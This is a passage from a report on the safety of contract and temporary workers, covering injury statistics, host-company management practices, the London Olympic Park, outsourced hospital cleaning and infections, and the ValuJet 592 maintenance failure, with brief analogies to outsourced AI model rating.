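The gap in the odds of death also remained after adjusting for age, experience, time into the working day and type of mine. The model's coefficients imply that contract workers' odds were about 3.0 times higher at surface mines and 1.7 times higher underground. Contract workers in the data had spent an average of 1.6 years at their current mine, compared with 7.5 years for the operators' employees. Each extra year at the mine was associated with about 4 percent lower odds that an accident was fatal, while total mining experience showed no such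 association. This fits the idea that knowing a site protects miners, although those who stay at one mine may also have safer jobs.

### Dangerous jobs and new workers

Researchers can compare people who do the same kind of work to check how much of a gap in injury rates comes from more dangerous jobs. Washington State's public insurer makes this easier than usual because it records hours and sorts jobs into risk classes, with separate classes for temporary agency workers.

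*Factors underlying observed injury rate differences between temporary workers and permanent peers* (Foley, 2017) used these records to compare claims for lost workdays from 2011 to 2015. Temporary workers' claim rate was 1.44 times that of permanent workers in matching classes, and adjusting for the mix of work raised the ratio to 2.01. The adjustment should have lowered the ratio if temporary workers had been concentrated in the riskier classes, but hosts could still have given them the worst tasks within a class, such as the heaviest lifting in a warehouse. SHARP's *Temporary Worker Injury Claims* (2023) put the adjusted ratio at 1.66 for 2016 to 2021, because temporary workers' claim rates had fallen faster than those of permanent workers.

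Foley also interviewed 194 temporary and 266 permanent workers who had filed injury claims. The temporary workers reported less exposure to several hazards, including falls and dust. But more than 40 percent said the host had never given them safety training, compared with about 25 percent of permanent workers, and they were less likely to say that the host had checked whether they had done similar work before. This suggests that the problem was poor preparation rather than dangerous assignments. However, Foley warns that newcomers may not recognize the hazards around them. Everyone in the sample had already been injured, so the interviews cannot show which of these differences led to injuries.

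Foley's claim rates are not adjusted for age or time in the job. *Associations between temporary employment and occupational injury* (Benavides, 2006) makes both adjustments, using Spanish government records of 1,500 fatal and 1.8 million non-fatal injuries from 2000 and 2001. Before adjustment, temporary workers had 2.94 times the non-fatal injury rate of permanent workers and 2.54 times the fatal rate. After adjustment for sex, age, occupation and especially length of employment, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.07, and neither differed significantly from 1.

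Temporary work can still raise the risk of injury. The adjusted figure compares a temporary worker with a permanent worker who has been there equally long, but temporary workers are new more often because their assignments are short. Someone who takes six two-month assignments in a year goes through six first weeks. A Canadian study cited by Foley found that workers in their first month with an employer were four times as likely to have a lost-workday claim as those with more than a year. The Spanish result therefore suggests that temporary work causes injuries by repeatedly making people newcomers, and that hosts could prevent some of these injuries by keeping the same people longer or preparing newcomers better.

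Other European studies have not consistently found a gap. *Job tenure and work injuries*, an Italian study, cites a review in which only seven of thirteen studies found a higher injury risk among fixed-term workers. *Relationships between irregular work arrangements and occupational injuries in EU 27* analyzed a 2010 survey of 26,839 workers and found no significant link between type of contract and injury. But the host may employ a fixed-term worker directly, so that one employer is responsible for both training and supervision. These results are therefore weaker evidence about contractors and agency workers than about workers on short contracts.

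Injury rates can depend heavily on hours that are poorly recorded, as in Ohio. Al-Tarawneh and colleagues analyzed more than 1.3 million compensation claims from 2001 to 2013, about 45,000 of them from temporary agency workers. The state insurer did not collect hours, so the researchers used payroll instead. A payroll of $40,000 could pay for 2,000 hours at $20 an hour or 4,000 hours at $10. For the same number of injuries, the hourly injury rate would be half as high in the second case.

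Injured permanent workers in Ohio had typically earned about twice as much a week as injured temporary workers. The injury rate for temporary workers was 2.29 times that of permanent workers in the same kind of job if this gap came only from working fewer hours, and 1.06 times if it came only from lower hourly pay. The true ratio is between these. The researchers could not adjust for age or time in the job, which would probably have reduced the ratio further.

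Counting workers instead of hours worked can also mislead. *Health Equity and Worker Justice in Temporary Staffing* points out that Illinois's official employment figures give the number of temporary workers at one moment, while many more people hold those jobs over a year.

### Why injuries go unreported

Foley cites research on low-wage workers in Los Angeles who did not report injuries because they worried about future jobs, but the research did not compare temporary workers with direct employees. Agency managers and hosts told Foley that many temporary workers hoped the host would hire them permanently, which often happened after three to six months. These workers have a reason to hide minor injuries. Their fear may be justified. In the mining data, contract workers lost their jobs or had to transfer permanently in 7.9 percent of reported accidents, compared with 3.8 percent for operators'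 employees. More serious injuries among contract workers may explain part of the difference.

Contractors have their own reason to keep recorded injury rates low. Philips and Waitzman note that host companies tend to rely on injury rates and compensation records when screening contractors, partly because the data are cheap to obtain. A contractor that records every injury may therefore lose work to one that does not.

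*Workers' Compensation Claims by Temporary Help Services Workers and Traditional Employees*, however, used a survey of 30,000 adults and found that, among people with a work-related injury or illness, temporary agency workers were about 15 percent more likely to file a claim. The paper links this to the theory that agency workers file more false claims because the agency cannot see what happens at the host's site. Foley's data give that theory little support, because back strains and similar complaints, which are easier to fake than a broken arm, made up a slightly smaller share of claims among temporary workers than among permanent workers.

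A 15 percent difference in claiming would not fully explain Washington's gap, since dividing the newer ratio of 1.66 by 1.15 still leaves 1.44, but it would account for the whole gap in Ohio's lower estimate. The survey also provides little evidence of whether temporary workers tell the host about minor injuries and near misses, because they can claim compensation through the agency without discussing the hazard with anyone who controls it.

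### Injury rates and rare large accidents

According to the U.S. Department of Labor, BP's Texas City refinery, like the Phillips complex in Pasadena, reported very low injury rates for its own employees before its 2005 explosion, which killed 15 people. All 15 worked for other companies, so BP's own rate did not include their deaths. But counting contract workers' everyday injuries would not necessarily have given warning of the explosion either.

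Recordable injury rates can fall while deaths rise. Frost (2026), in *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, reports that the recordable injury rate among IOGP members fell by 6 percent in 2025 while their fatal accident rate rose by 75 percent, with 52 deaths. Among marine contractors, the recordable rate fell from 1.10 to 0.98 while deaths rose from three to seven, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Offshore fatalities more than double despite lower injury rates, warns new report*. The marine numbers are so small that the rise in deaths could be due to chance.

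Deaths are also a poor guide to process safety. IOGP members had fewer deaths from process safety accidents in 2025 than in 2024, but the same number of process safety events in the most serious category. Frost notes that these events could easily have killed more people.

The risk of a major accident is even harder to judge from a single plant's record. Suppose cuts in maintenance double the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of ten years without an explosion falls from 99 percent to 98 percent, so a decade without one is almost no evidence that the cuts were safe. The site-wide injury count that the John Gray study recommended would not solve this problem.

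Regulators and companies therefore also need to track the faults that come before a large accident. The Norwegian offshore regulator, Havtil, publishes major-accident indicators separately. In the United States, after Texas City, OSHA began inspecting refineries' process safety systems directly. Inspectors found that equipment tests had been missed and that managers had never acted on some hazard analyses. After an explosion killed two workers at the Delek refinery in Tyler, Texas, the U.S. Department of Labor noted that the pipe that failed had already ruptured once in the previous few years.

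## Management practices that reduced contractor accidents

A host company can influence contractors' safety when it chooses them, while they work, and when it decides whether to hire them again. Several practices are associated with lower injury rates, but researchers have mostly compared sites that use a practice with sites that don't, and these sites tend to differ in other ways too.

Much of the evidence comes from *Making Zero Accidents A Reality* (2002), a study of 44 plant shutdowns by the Construction Industry Institute. The institute is based at the University of Texas at Austin, and its members include large plant owners and construction firms. Shutdowns are hard to run safely because the plant earns nothing while it is closed, so the contractor has to hire quickly and often works around the clock. Yet the median shutdown had fewer than 0.7 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked,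 and 22 had none. For comparison, *Factors That Influence Safety Performance of Specialty Contractors* (Hinze and Gambatese, 2003) gives a national average of 8.5 in 2000 for specialty contractors, which are firms in a single trade such as roofing or plumbing.

The choice of projects may explain much of this difference. Contractors took part voluntarily, and a few specialized firms ran the shutdowns. All 44 projects had accident rates well below the construction industry's average, so the study may miss factors that make a project unsafe.

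Chance also strongly affects injury rates on such short jobs. In a two-week shutdown, a hundred people working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, put in 16,800 hours. A single recordable injury would raise the shutdown's rate from zero to 11.9. If the true rate were 0.7, the shutdown would have a 94 percent chance of finishing with no recordable injuries, and if it were three times as high, the chance would still be 84 percent.

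Hinze and Gambatese, who both worked on the shutdown study, also surveyed three groups with more ordinary safety records: contractors in Nevada, roofers in Florida and the regional offices of a national mechanical contractor. The groups' median injury rates ranged from about 10 to 12. Many replies left out the hours or injuries needed to calculate a rate, so most comparisons rest on fewer than 45 firms or offices. The researchers called their results "largely inconclusive".

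### Screening contractors before they bid

In prequalification, a host checks a contractor's safety record and systems before letting it bid or start work. Philips and Waitzman describe four levels of checking at PICS, a company that screens contractors for many hosts. PICS starts with a questionnaire and a review of the contractor's safety manual, and can go on to audit the contractor's office and one of its active worksites. The hosts that Philips and Waitzman surveyed failed about 14 percent of contractors on average.

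Screening contractors on past injuries makes sense only if past injuries predict later ones. Using PICS records, Philips and Waitzman compared the logarithms of contractors' past lost-workday injury rates, measured over two years, and their current rates. The slope was 0.87, so a contractor with twice another's past rate had a current rate about 83 percent higher (2^0.87 = 1.83). They also tested the experience modification rate, an insurance measure that compares a firm's compensation claims with those expected for similar firms. It predicted injuries less well than past injury rates did, but the two measures together predicted them better than either alone.

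The true relationship may be weaker. Philips and Waitzman acknowledge that other researchers had generally not found such a close relationship. Zero has no logarithm, so their analysis probably left out contractors with no lost-workday injuries in one of the periods. Leaving them out would create a correlation even among equally safe contractors. A firm that works 20,000 hours a year and has at least one injury must have a rate of 10 or more, while a firm with 2,000,000 hours can have a rate of 0.1. If the analysis keeps only firms with injuries in both periods, small firms will tend to have high rates both times because they are small.

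Other research supports a more limited role for past records. ISHN's *Research offers you tools & metrics to improve contractor safety* (2009) summarizes a study of which measures predict deaths and serious injuries among contractors. Lost-workday rates, OSHA compliance and past deaths all had some predictive value, which varied with the industry and the severity of the injury. A host that applies one cutoff to every trade will therefore misjudge some contractors.

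Hosts also ask about a contractor's current safety systems. Among 526 contractors, Philips and Waitzman found that those with a company safety director had injury rates about 72 percent lower than those without one, and those with a program to improve workers' safety habits had rates about 64 percent lower. In a model that also included past injury records, the differences shrank to 23 percent and 5 percent, and the 5 percent difference could easily be due to chance. Knowing about a safety-habits program therefore added little to what a host could learn from the contractor's injury record.

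Contractors can also learn to pass the checks. Philips and Waitzman describe an escalation in which a contractor copies a safety policy from the internet, the screener phones to ask about it, and the contractor hires a consultant to learn what to say. The screener then has to send someone to question workers on site, which costs much more.

It is less clear whether screening itself makes contractors safer. In Philips and Waitzman's analysis of 114 contractors, doubling the number of screening requirements was associated with a current injury rate about 11 percent lower, with a plausible range of 2 to 18 percent. (They report 16 percent because they read the logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage.) But the injury data covered all of each contractor's work, including jobs for hosts that did no screening, and the study had no comparison group of unscreened contractors.

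Long subcontracting chains make screening harder because each layer adds firms to check and contractors often choose their subcontractors late in the bidding. In the United Kingdom, specialist companies do a basic check for many hosts at once, and the hosts look more closely at the firms that bid. These checks don't protect against explosions if they cover only everyday injuries, so Philips and Waitzman suggest adding data on near misses and audits of process safety.

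### Contract terms and training at the site

In its contracts, a host can set safety standards that go beyond its legal duties and make payment or continued work depend on meeting them. An AI developer can do the same with the firms that test its models. The evidence that such terms reduce accidents is weak, because hosts usually introduce them along with other measures. The terms are harder to enforce when only one contractor can do the work or when the work is an emergency, and hosts often waive their screening rules in those situations too.

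A contract's deadline may affect safety as much as its safety clauses. In the Construction Industry Institute study, shutdowns that lasted less than two weeks and gave workers one day off a week had lower injury rates than those that ran seven days a week for more than four weeks. The institute attributes the difference to fatigue. The host usually decides how soon it needs the plant back, so it influences this risk before the contractor arrives.

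Training by the host is meant to teach contract workers about the particular site. Shutdowns that gave every new worker an orientation had lower injury rates, and the institute recommends that subcontractors' workers attend the same session as everyone else. Rates were also lower where the contractor began hiring two to six weeks before the shutdown, which left time for training, and where workers had come from similar projects. Rebitzer found that training by petrochemical hosts was associated with fewer injuries than training by contractors. Together, these findings make the evidence for host training stronger than for most practices, though still not conclusive.

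Hinze and Gambatese found that roofing firms whose hires in the past year equaled less than half their usual workforce had a median injury rate of 4.35, compared with 17.39 for firms with higher turnover. This fits the Spanish finding that much of temporary workers' extra risk comes from being new. However, bad working conditions could cause both injuries and resignations.

The results on who should do the training are harder to apply to hosts. Offices of the mechanical contractor that used their own staff as trainers had a median rate below 4, while those that used outside trainers had a rate of 13.33. But the staff trainers worked for the contractor, so the comparison suggests that the benefit comes from trainers knowing the work rather than from the host employing them. Only nine offices used outside trainers, so the difference could be due to chance.

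### Planning, permits and supervision

In pre-task planning, a crew works out the steps, hazards and precautions for a task before starting it, and does so again whenever the task changes, often several times a day. During planning, the host's staff can point out hazards such as a live pipe or another crew working overhead. In the study, shutdowns with pre-task planning had lower injury rates, as did those that scheduled work by the hour instead of by the day. Most shutdowns did pre-task planning, though, so the group without it was small. Well-organized projects may also be safer for other reasons.

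A work permit adds a formal check by the host. It typically states the job, the place, the time and the equipment to be isolated, and someone with authority over the plant must sign it. Permits are meant to prevent accidents such as the one at the Deer Park refinery, where contract workers opened the wrong piece of pipe.

The evidence for permits comes mainly from accident investigations. Frost reports that 85 percent of the fatal incidents among members of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) in 2025 involved a breach of at least one of its nine "Life-Saving Rules". IOGP linked four of that year's 40 fatal incidents to the rule on isolating energy sources and one to the rule on work authorization, which covers permits. To estimate how much permits reduce risk, researchers would also need to know how often people broke these rules without anyone dying.

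Supervision also seems to matter. Shutdowns with crews of fewer than seven people had lower injury rates than those with crews of more than twelve. At the mechanical contractor, offices where forepersons did the site safety inspections had a median rate of 5.33, compared with 11.43 at its other offices, though this result could also be due to chance.

Hinze and Gambatese also describe earlier research for the institute, which concluded that a subcontractor's safety depended more on the general contractor above it than on the subcontractor itself. On large projects, subcontractors did better when the general contractor employed a full-time safety director, discussed safety at coordination meetings and monitored their performance. Hosts are in a similar position at the top of a chain, so those that keep their distance because of liability may be giving up one of the main ways to make contractors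 safer.

### Committees, incident counts and rewards

Joint committees let workers raise hazards with managers who can fix them. Injury rates were lower at shutdowns where the committee included a member from every trade than at those where it included only managers. Rates were also lower where subcontractors had to attend regular safety meetings. The committees may have prevented accidents, but managers who invite workers onto a committee are probably also more willing to listen to them elsewhere, which could explain some of the difference.

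The John Gray study recommended a site-wide incident count that includes contract workers as well as employees. Such a count can prevent injuries only if someone investigates the incidents and makes changes in response. The closest evidence for this in the shutdown study is that firms that investigated every near miss had lower injury rates than firms that investigated only the serious ones.

Combining reports from several companies can also count the same injuries and hours twice. For the Construction Industry Institute's *2025 Safety Summary Report* (2026), owners and contractors both reported on their own employees and their contractors' employees, so the totals may include some duplicates. The 61 organizations recorded 2,138 injuries in 1.9 billion hours, a rate of 0.22. A host that runs its own count can avoid double counting by recording each injured person's employer.

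Rewarding contractors for low injury rates is the most doubtful practice. Under an incentivized contract, a contractor earns extra money if its recordable injury rate stays below a target. Shutdowns with these contracts had lower recorded rates, but the contracts also give contractors another reason not to record injuries. Comparing severe injuries would be a better test.

Rewards for workers have the same problem. In the Nevada survey, firms with safety incentives had a median rate of 11.33, compared with 14.04 for firms without them. The Florida roofers showed the opposite pattern, and the result was statistically stronger. Firms with incentives had a rate of 17.39, compared with 9.5 for firms without them. The shutdown study found lower rates where rewards depended on safe behavior as well as injuries. At the mechanical contractor, offices that tested workers for drugs after accidents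 also reported far fewer injuries, but a worker who expects a drug test after reporting a cut has an extra reason not to report it.

Hosts can also remove an unsafe contractor from the site or from the list of firms allowed to bid. Philips and Waitzman argue that a clear pass-or-fail standard encourages contractors to improve because those that fail know why. If a host instead awards points for both safety and price, a contractor that loses can come back with a lower price and the same safety record. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it against accident figures. Removal may also make contractors less willing to report problems.

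### The London 2012 Olympic Park

The construction of the Olympic Park combined many of these practices under one client. The Olympic Delivery Authority, a public body, hired a company called CLM to manage the work. Each primary contractor, known as Tier 1, was responsible for a project such as the Aquatics Centre. Tier 1 contractors hired Tier 2 subcontractors, which hired Tier 3 subcontractors. About 12,000 people worked on the site at the peak.

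*Safety culture on the Olympic Park* (Healey and Sugden, 2012) reports that the client included a health, safety and environment standard in the instructions for every construction project. Each Tier 1 contractor had to run a program to encourage safe behavior and adopt a "no blame" culture, and its chief executive had to report regularly to the client's board on safety. The contractors could choose their own methods. Leaders from the different venues met to compare near misses and share solutions, and the client made companies survey their workers about safety. *Leadership and worker involvement on the Olympic Park*, a report for Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also examined daily activity briefings and training in safe behavior on selected projects.

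The Health and Safety Laboratory, the regulator's research arm, gives the Olympic Park's final rate as 0.16 accidents per 100,000 hours, compared with 0.55 for the building industry and 0.21 for all industries. These rates count only accidents serious enough that employers must report them to the regulator, so doubling the Park's rate would not make it comparable with American rates per 200,000 hours. The work took more than 80 million hours, according to ISHN's *Olympic accomplishment no fatalities in 80 million hours worked on construction*. Over that many hours, the Park's rate gives about 130 accidents and the building industry's rate about 440, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

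Under-reporting probably can't explain all of it either. By October 2011 the regulator had received 122 reports for 66 million hours, according to Wired-Gov, which gives a similar rate of 0.18 per 100,000 hours. Personnel Today's *Olympic construction project praised for safety measures* quotes the client's head of safety, Lawrence Waterman, as saying that high levels of reporting gave him "full confidence in our data".

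The absence of work-related deaths is weaker evidence. British construction had 2.2 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2009/10. Eighty million hours is about 40,000 years of full-time work, so at that rate a project of this size would average 0.9 deaths and have roughly a 40 percent chance of none.

Other features of the project may also have made it safer. It was prestigious, it lasted for years, and the client could choose among large contractors, whereas the industry average includes small builders. Some people attributed the record to generous funding. In SHP's *Respect and clarity key to Olympics safety record*, a representative of the client denied that it had paid extra for safety and said the prices were good value.

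Employment terms are another possible explanation. According to the construction union Ucatt, as reported by The Construction Index, the accident rate at the Olympic Village, part of the same construction program, was 66 percent higher than at the Park. The union attributed the Park's better record to direct employment. But the Village was a housing project and the Park was mostly sports venues and infrastructure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direct employment.

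Workers at the Park mostly described managers who listened. Healey and Sugden held 10 focus groups and 12 interviews at seven companies. Workers praised one project director for being approachable, and he said he took off his tie before talking to construction workers. When workers complained about a dangerous road crossing, managers had a scaffold bridge built despite a general policy against such bridges. Managers also delayed one job until workers were trained on a new piece of lifting equipment. The researchers chose the seven companies because they had the best or most improved survey scores, so these accounts may be more favorable than the average worker's.

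The survey received almost 10,000 responses from 20 companies. Average scores were higher than the best in the laboratory's database for British industry on all eight topics, including trust, peer attitudes and reporting. But the scores did not reliably predict accidents. Across the seven companies, higher scores were weakly associated with fewer injuries overall but with more of the serious accidents that employers must report. At two companies with data from several dates, scores rose as injury rates fell. Seven companies are too few to settle the question, but a host should not treat a good score as proof that a contractor is safe.

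Bolt (2012) concludes in *Pre-conditioning for success* that smaller construction projects could adapt many of the Park's principles. This is reasonable, though a small client has less power over its contractors than the Olympic Delivery Authority had.

### The gap between oil companies and their contractors

If these practices worked and spread widely, we might expect contract workers' death rates to approach those of company employees. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP) has collected data on both groups for decades. Its figures for 2016 and later years are below.

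| Year | Company deaths per 100 million hours | Contractor deaths per 100 million hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.90 | 1.97 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 0.30 | 1.62 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 0.89 | 1.49 | 1.7 |

The ratio changes a lot from year to year because few people die each year. The 5.4 for 2022 is based on only two deaths among company employees. From 2022 to 2025, 22 company employees died in about 3.5 billion hours of work and 122 contractors died in about 10.4 billion, so the contractor death rate was 1.9 times the company rate. The ratio in 2019 was about 2, according to JPT's *Industry sees fewer fatalities and injuries 2019*. The gap therefore does not seem to have closed, although JPT reports that the industry's overall death rate has fallen by more than 90 percent since 1985.

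Accidents that kill several people at once account for part of the gap between contract workers' and company employees' death rates. In 2025 contract workers had 1.08 fatal incidents per 100 million hours worked and company employees had 0.89, a ratio of only 1.2. In 2024 contract workers had the lower rate of fatal incidents. Contract workers may do more jobs in which one failure endangers a whole crew, or a few large accidents may have involved them by chance.

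Differences in the work probably explain some of the rest. In 2025, contract workers had 119 of the 124 lost-workday injuries in construction and 125 of the 144 in drilling and well work, but only 96 of the 150 in production. Without the hours worked in each activity, these counts can't show whether contract workers were more at risk than employees doing the same job.

The gap is smaller for less serious injuries. In 2025, contract workers' rates were 1.1 times the company rates for lost-time injuries, which include deaths, and 1.4 times for all recordable injuries. If contractors were failing to report minor injuries, we would expect the smallest gap in the recordable rate. Contractors may instead give injured people light duties, which keeps a case out of the lost-time figures but not the recordable ones.

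The mix of members also affects the series. Members' reported hours rose 28 percent in 2023 and 26 percent in 2024. If new or expanding members had unusually safe contractors, the gap would narrow without any contractor becoming safer.

### The strength of the evidence for each practice

The table grades the best evidence that each practice reduces accidents among contract workers. The strongest evidence would be a controlled comparison between sites that introduced a practice and similar sites that did not, but no practice has that support. The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison comes from the two Olympic Park companies, which used many practices at once.

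Controlled comparisons would need to be large. If the usual rate is 1.0 injury per 200,000 hours, each group would need about 30 million hours of work, or 15,000 people working full-time for a year, to give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction. Only very large hosts, or several hosts together, could provide that many workers.

| Practice | Grade | Best evidence | Main weakness |
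|---|---|---|---|
| Prequalification | Correlation | Past injury rates predict current ones in Philips and Waitzman's data | No comparison with unscreened contractors |
| Safety terms in the contract | Expert opinion | The Olympic Park's record is consistent with a benefit | The client used many other practices too |
| Site training by the host | Correlation | Rebitzer's worker survey and the shutdown study agree | Hosts that train contract workers may be safer in other ways |
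| Joint planning | Correlation | Shutdowns with pre-task planning had lower rates | Few shutdowns did without it |
| Work permits | Expert opinion | Investigations of fatal accidents | No data on how often people break the rules without an accident |
| Supervision | Correlation | Smaller crews had lower rates | Small samples |
| Joint worker-management committees | Correlation | Shutdowns with every trade represented had lower rates | Managers who invite workers may also listen more |
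| Site-wide incident counts | Expert opinion | Firms that investigated every near miss had lower rates | No study of the counts themselves |
| Rewards for low injury rates | Correlation, contradictory | Lower recorded rates under incentivized contracts | Rewards can discourage reporting, and Hinze and Gambatese found opposite results in two surveys |
| Removal of unsafe contractors | Expert opinion | Clear standards give contractors a reason to improve | No accident data, and removal may discourage reporting |

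## Hospital cleaning and aircraft maintenance: outsourced work that harmed others

Injury records measure harm to the workers themselves, but careless rating or testing of an AI model mostly harms other people, as do poor hospital cleaning and aircraft maintenance. Statistics show what happens when hospitals outsource cleaning, and a 1996 plane crash is documented in enough detail to show how one contractor's mistake got past everyone who could have caught it.

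### Cleaning contracts and infections

In 1983 the British government told hospitals to save money by inviting private firms to bid for cleaning, catering and laundry. Critics later blamed the contractors for the spread of MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. In 2008 Scotland ordered its hospitals to bring cleaning back in-house, and cases of another hospital infection, *C. difficile*, then fell. Scotland's health minister credited the return to in-house cleaning, but others credited more careful use of antibiotics.

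*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) compared hospitals in England, where outsourcing continued, using data from 126 trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals) from 2010 to 2014. Of these, 51 trusts used contractors for cleaning and 75 used their own staff. Every trust had to report its MRSA bloodstream infections, which the researchers measured per 100,000 bed-days (one bed-day is one patient in hospital for one day).

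In 2010 the outsourced trusts averaged 2.28 infections per 100,000 bed-days and the in-house trusts 1.46, a gap of 56 percent. But the two groups differed in other ways, so the researchers matched outsourced trusts with in-house trusts in the same region that were similar in size and in the number and type of sites. They found matches for 92 trusts. Over the whole period, the matched outsourced trusts had 1.34 infections per 100,000 bed-days and the in-house trusts 1.05, a gap of 28 percent. A regression on all the trusts gave a gap of 20 percent.

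Outsourced cleaning was also cheaper, by £236 per bed per year out of about £3,100. A trust with 1,000 beds, all occupied, would save £236,000 a year and have about one extra MRSA bloodstream infection. Dirty wards can spread other infections too, but the researchers had comparable figures only for MRSA, so they could not work out whether the saving covers the full cost of the harm.

The outsourced trusts employed about 126 cleaners per 1,000 beds, compared with 133 at the in-house trusts. *Measuring the effect of enhanced cleaning in a UK hospital* (Dancer, White and colleagues, 2009) provides experimental evidence that staff numbers matter. The trial gave each of two matched wards an extra weekday cleaner for six months. MRSA infections fell by 27 percent, according to Toffolutti and colleagues, and the benefit disappeared when the cleaner left. But the trial added one cleaner per ward,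 while the difference between the two groups of trusts is only about one cleaner for every six wards, assuming 25 beds per ward. Staff numbers therefore probably explain only a small part of the infection gap. Training, supervision or some hidden difference between the trusts would have to explain the rest.

The study's main weakness is that trusts that outsourced cleaning may have differed from the others in ways it did not measure. The researchers had no data on how ill each trust's patients were. A trust short of money might also outsource its cleaning and cut back on nurses, and the nursing cuts could cause the infections. Older inspection data gave no sign that the outsourcing trusts had been dirtier beforehand, but the researchers warned that this did not rule the problem out. A statistical correction for how trusts came to outsource hardly changed the estimated gap, but made it so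 imprecise that it was consistent with no difference. The researchers could not compare trusts before and after a switch because only four had switched completely, probably in response to performance problems.

A later English study, *Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019), addresses some of these objections by following trusts over time and controlling for constant differences between them, such as an old building. It too found that contracted cleaning was cheaper, lower in quality and associated with higher infection rates. Both studies cover the same health service, so they are not fully independent. A trust that changes its cleaners during a crisis could also still distort the later result.

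Litwin, Avgar and Becker (2017), in *Superbugs versus Outsourced Cleaners*, found a similar link between outsourced cleaning and *C. difficile* in California's general hospitals. Jacobs, in *When Outsourcing Turns Deadly*, reports that hospitals that outsourced half of their cleaning staff had twice as many cases as those that employed all their cleaners directly. Similar results for two infections in two countries are unlikely to be due to chance, though neither country's evidence comes from an experiment.

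Whether the contractors are to blame is less clear. An article in the trade magazine Infection Control Today argues that many outside firms can clean well and that the fault lies largely with hospitals, which cut cleaning budgets because nobody sees the infections that good cleaning prevents. *Not in their hands only*, a paper on hospital hygiene, links poor cleaning to rapid bed turnover and time pressure, the second of which also affects AI raters. A hospital that outsources to save money may get dirtier wards simply because it buys less cleaning.

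Some problems do seem to arise because people who work together have different employers. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Zuberi's book on outsourced hospital staff describes cleaners who had little training, no clean mops, and managers who worked elsewhere. A nurse who wants a room cleaned differently then has no manager nearby to ask.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A cleaning contract can easily state how often to mop a floor, but it is much harder to state how well. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem to help governments decide whether to run services such as prisons themselves. Its central assumption is that contracts are incomplete, meaning that the buyer and the provider can both see the quality of the work but can't fully describe it in advance or prove it to a court.

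In the model, the outcome depends on who controls the decisions that the contract leaves open. A contractor can cut costs without asking the government as long as it meets the contract's written terms, whereas an in-house manager needs permission, so the government can weigh the loss of quality first.

Suppose the provider puts effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort costs *e*, saves 4√*e* and destroys quality worth 2√*e*. The contractor keeps the savings and ignores the lost quality, so it maximizes 4√*e* − *e*. An extra unit of effort saves 2/√*e* and costs 1, so the contractor stops when these are equal, at *e* = 4. It saves 8 at a cost of 4, for a profit of 4. But the public loses quality worth 4, so the net gain to society is zero.

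The best choice for society maximizes 4√*e* − 2√*e* − *e*, which simplifies to 2√*e* − *e*. The maximum is at *e* = 1, where the net gain is 1.

An in-house manager errs in the opposite direction. The model assumes the manager and the government split the net benefit of any change equally, so the manager receives half of 2√*e* but bears all the effort. The manager therefore maximizes √*e* − *e* and chooses *e* = 1/4.

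| Who chooses | Effort | Savings | Quality lost | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's best choice | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| In-house manager | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

In-house provision wins here, but the result depends on how much damage the cost cutting does. If the loss of quality is *k*√*e* instead of 2√*e*, the contractor still chooses *e* = 4 and the net gain is 4 − 2*k*. With an in-house manager it is 3(4 − *k*)²/16. The two are equal when *k* = 4/3, so outsourcing is better in this example if cost cutting destroys less than a third of the value it saves. (Hart and colleagues assume that damage rises at least in proportion to effort, which is not true of a square root, but the calculation works in the same way.)

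In the model, outsourcing is also better when a service needs new ideas and its in-house staff have little reason to offer them. A contractor that finds a way to improve quality can negotiate a higher price and keep half the gain. An employee also gets half if the employer can't carry out the idea without them, but less if someone else could do it. Suppose effort *i* costs *i* and adds quality worth 4√*i*. The contractor chooses *i* = 1, for a net gain of 3. An employee whose employer could obtain half of the benefit without them chooses *i* = 1/4, for a net gain of 1.75. The employee's weaker bargaining position also lowers the gain from their cost cutting to 0.44. The total gain is 3 with the contractor and 2.19 with the employee, so outsourcing is better even though the contractor's cost cutting brings society no net gain.

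Competition can further strengthen the case for outsourcing. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a contractor that lets quality slip loses money. Hart and colleagues think this is plausible for schools but probably not for health care, and a patient can't see bacteria on a bed rail. Users of an AI model similarly can't see how carefully someone rated the answers used to train it.

The model predicts that a contractor will always have lower costs but may provide lower or higher quality. The cheaper cleaning in England fits the prediction about costs. The higher infection rates do not test the model, because it allows for either result, but they suggest that cutting costs in hospital cleaning does real damage.

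### ValuJet Flight 592

Contracts can also fail when they do specify the work. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire soon after leaving Miami for Atlanta. It crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the fire to five boxes of used aircraft parts in the hold (*In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain*, 1997).

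The boxes held chemical oxygen generators, steel cylinders that supply oxygen to passengers' masks if a cabin loses pressure. When a passenger pulls on a mask, a pin comes out and a spring sets off a small explosive charge. This starts a reaction that releases oxygen and heats the cylinder to as much as 500°F. A plastic cap over the firing mechanism prevents accidental firing while the generator is out of the plane.

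ValuJet had bought three used jets and sent them to SabreTech, a repair company in Miami. Most of the oxygen generators on two of them had passed their 12-year limit, so SabreTech's mechanics replaced about 144. About six of the old ones had already fired. ValuJet's work card, the list of steps a mechanic signs, required a safety cap on each of the rest, but SabreTech had none in stock. Its contract appeared to make ValuJet responsible for supplying such unusual items, but SabreTech never asked for the caps and ValuJet never sent them.

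Two mechanics signed the cards anyway. One of them had removed only about ten generators himself, and said that his lead mechanic had told him to "go out there and sell this job". An inspector who knew about the missing caps signed after hearing that the parts department would deal with it. Both mechanics said they had been thinking about whether the jets were fit to fly. The jets had new generators by then, and the mechanics saw the old ones, which were now the danger, as scrap.

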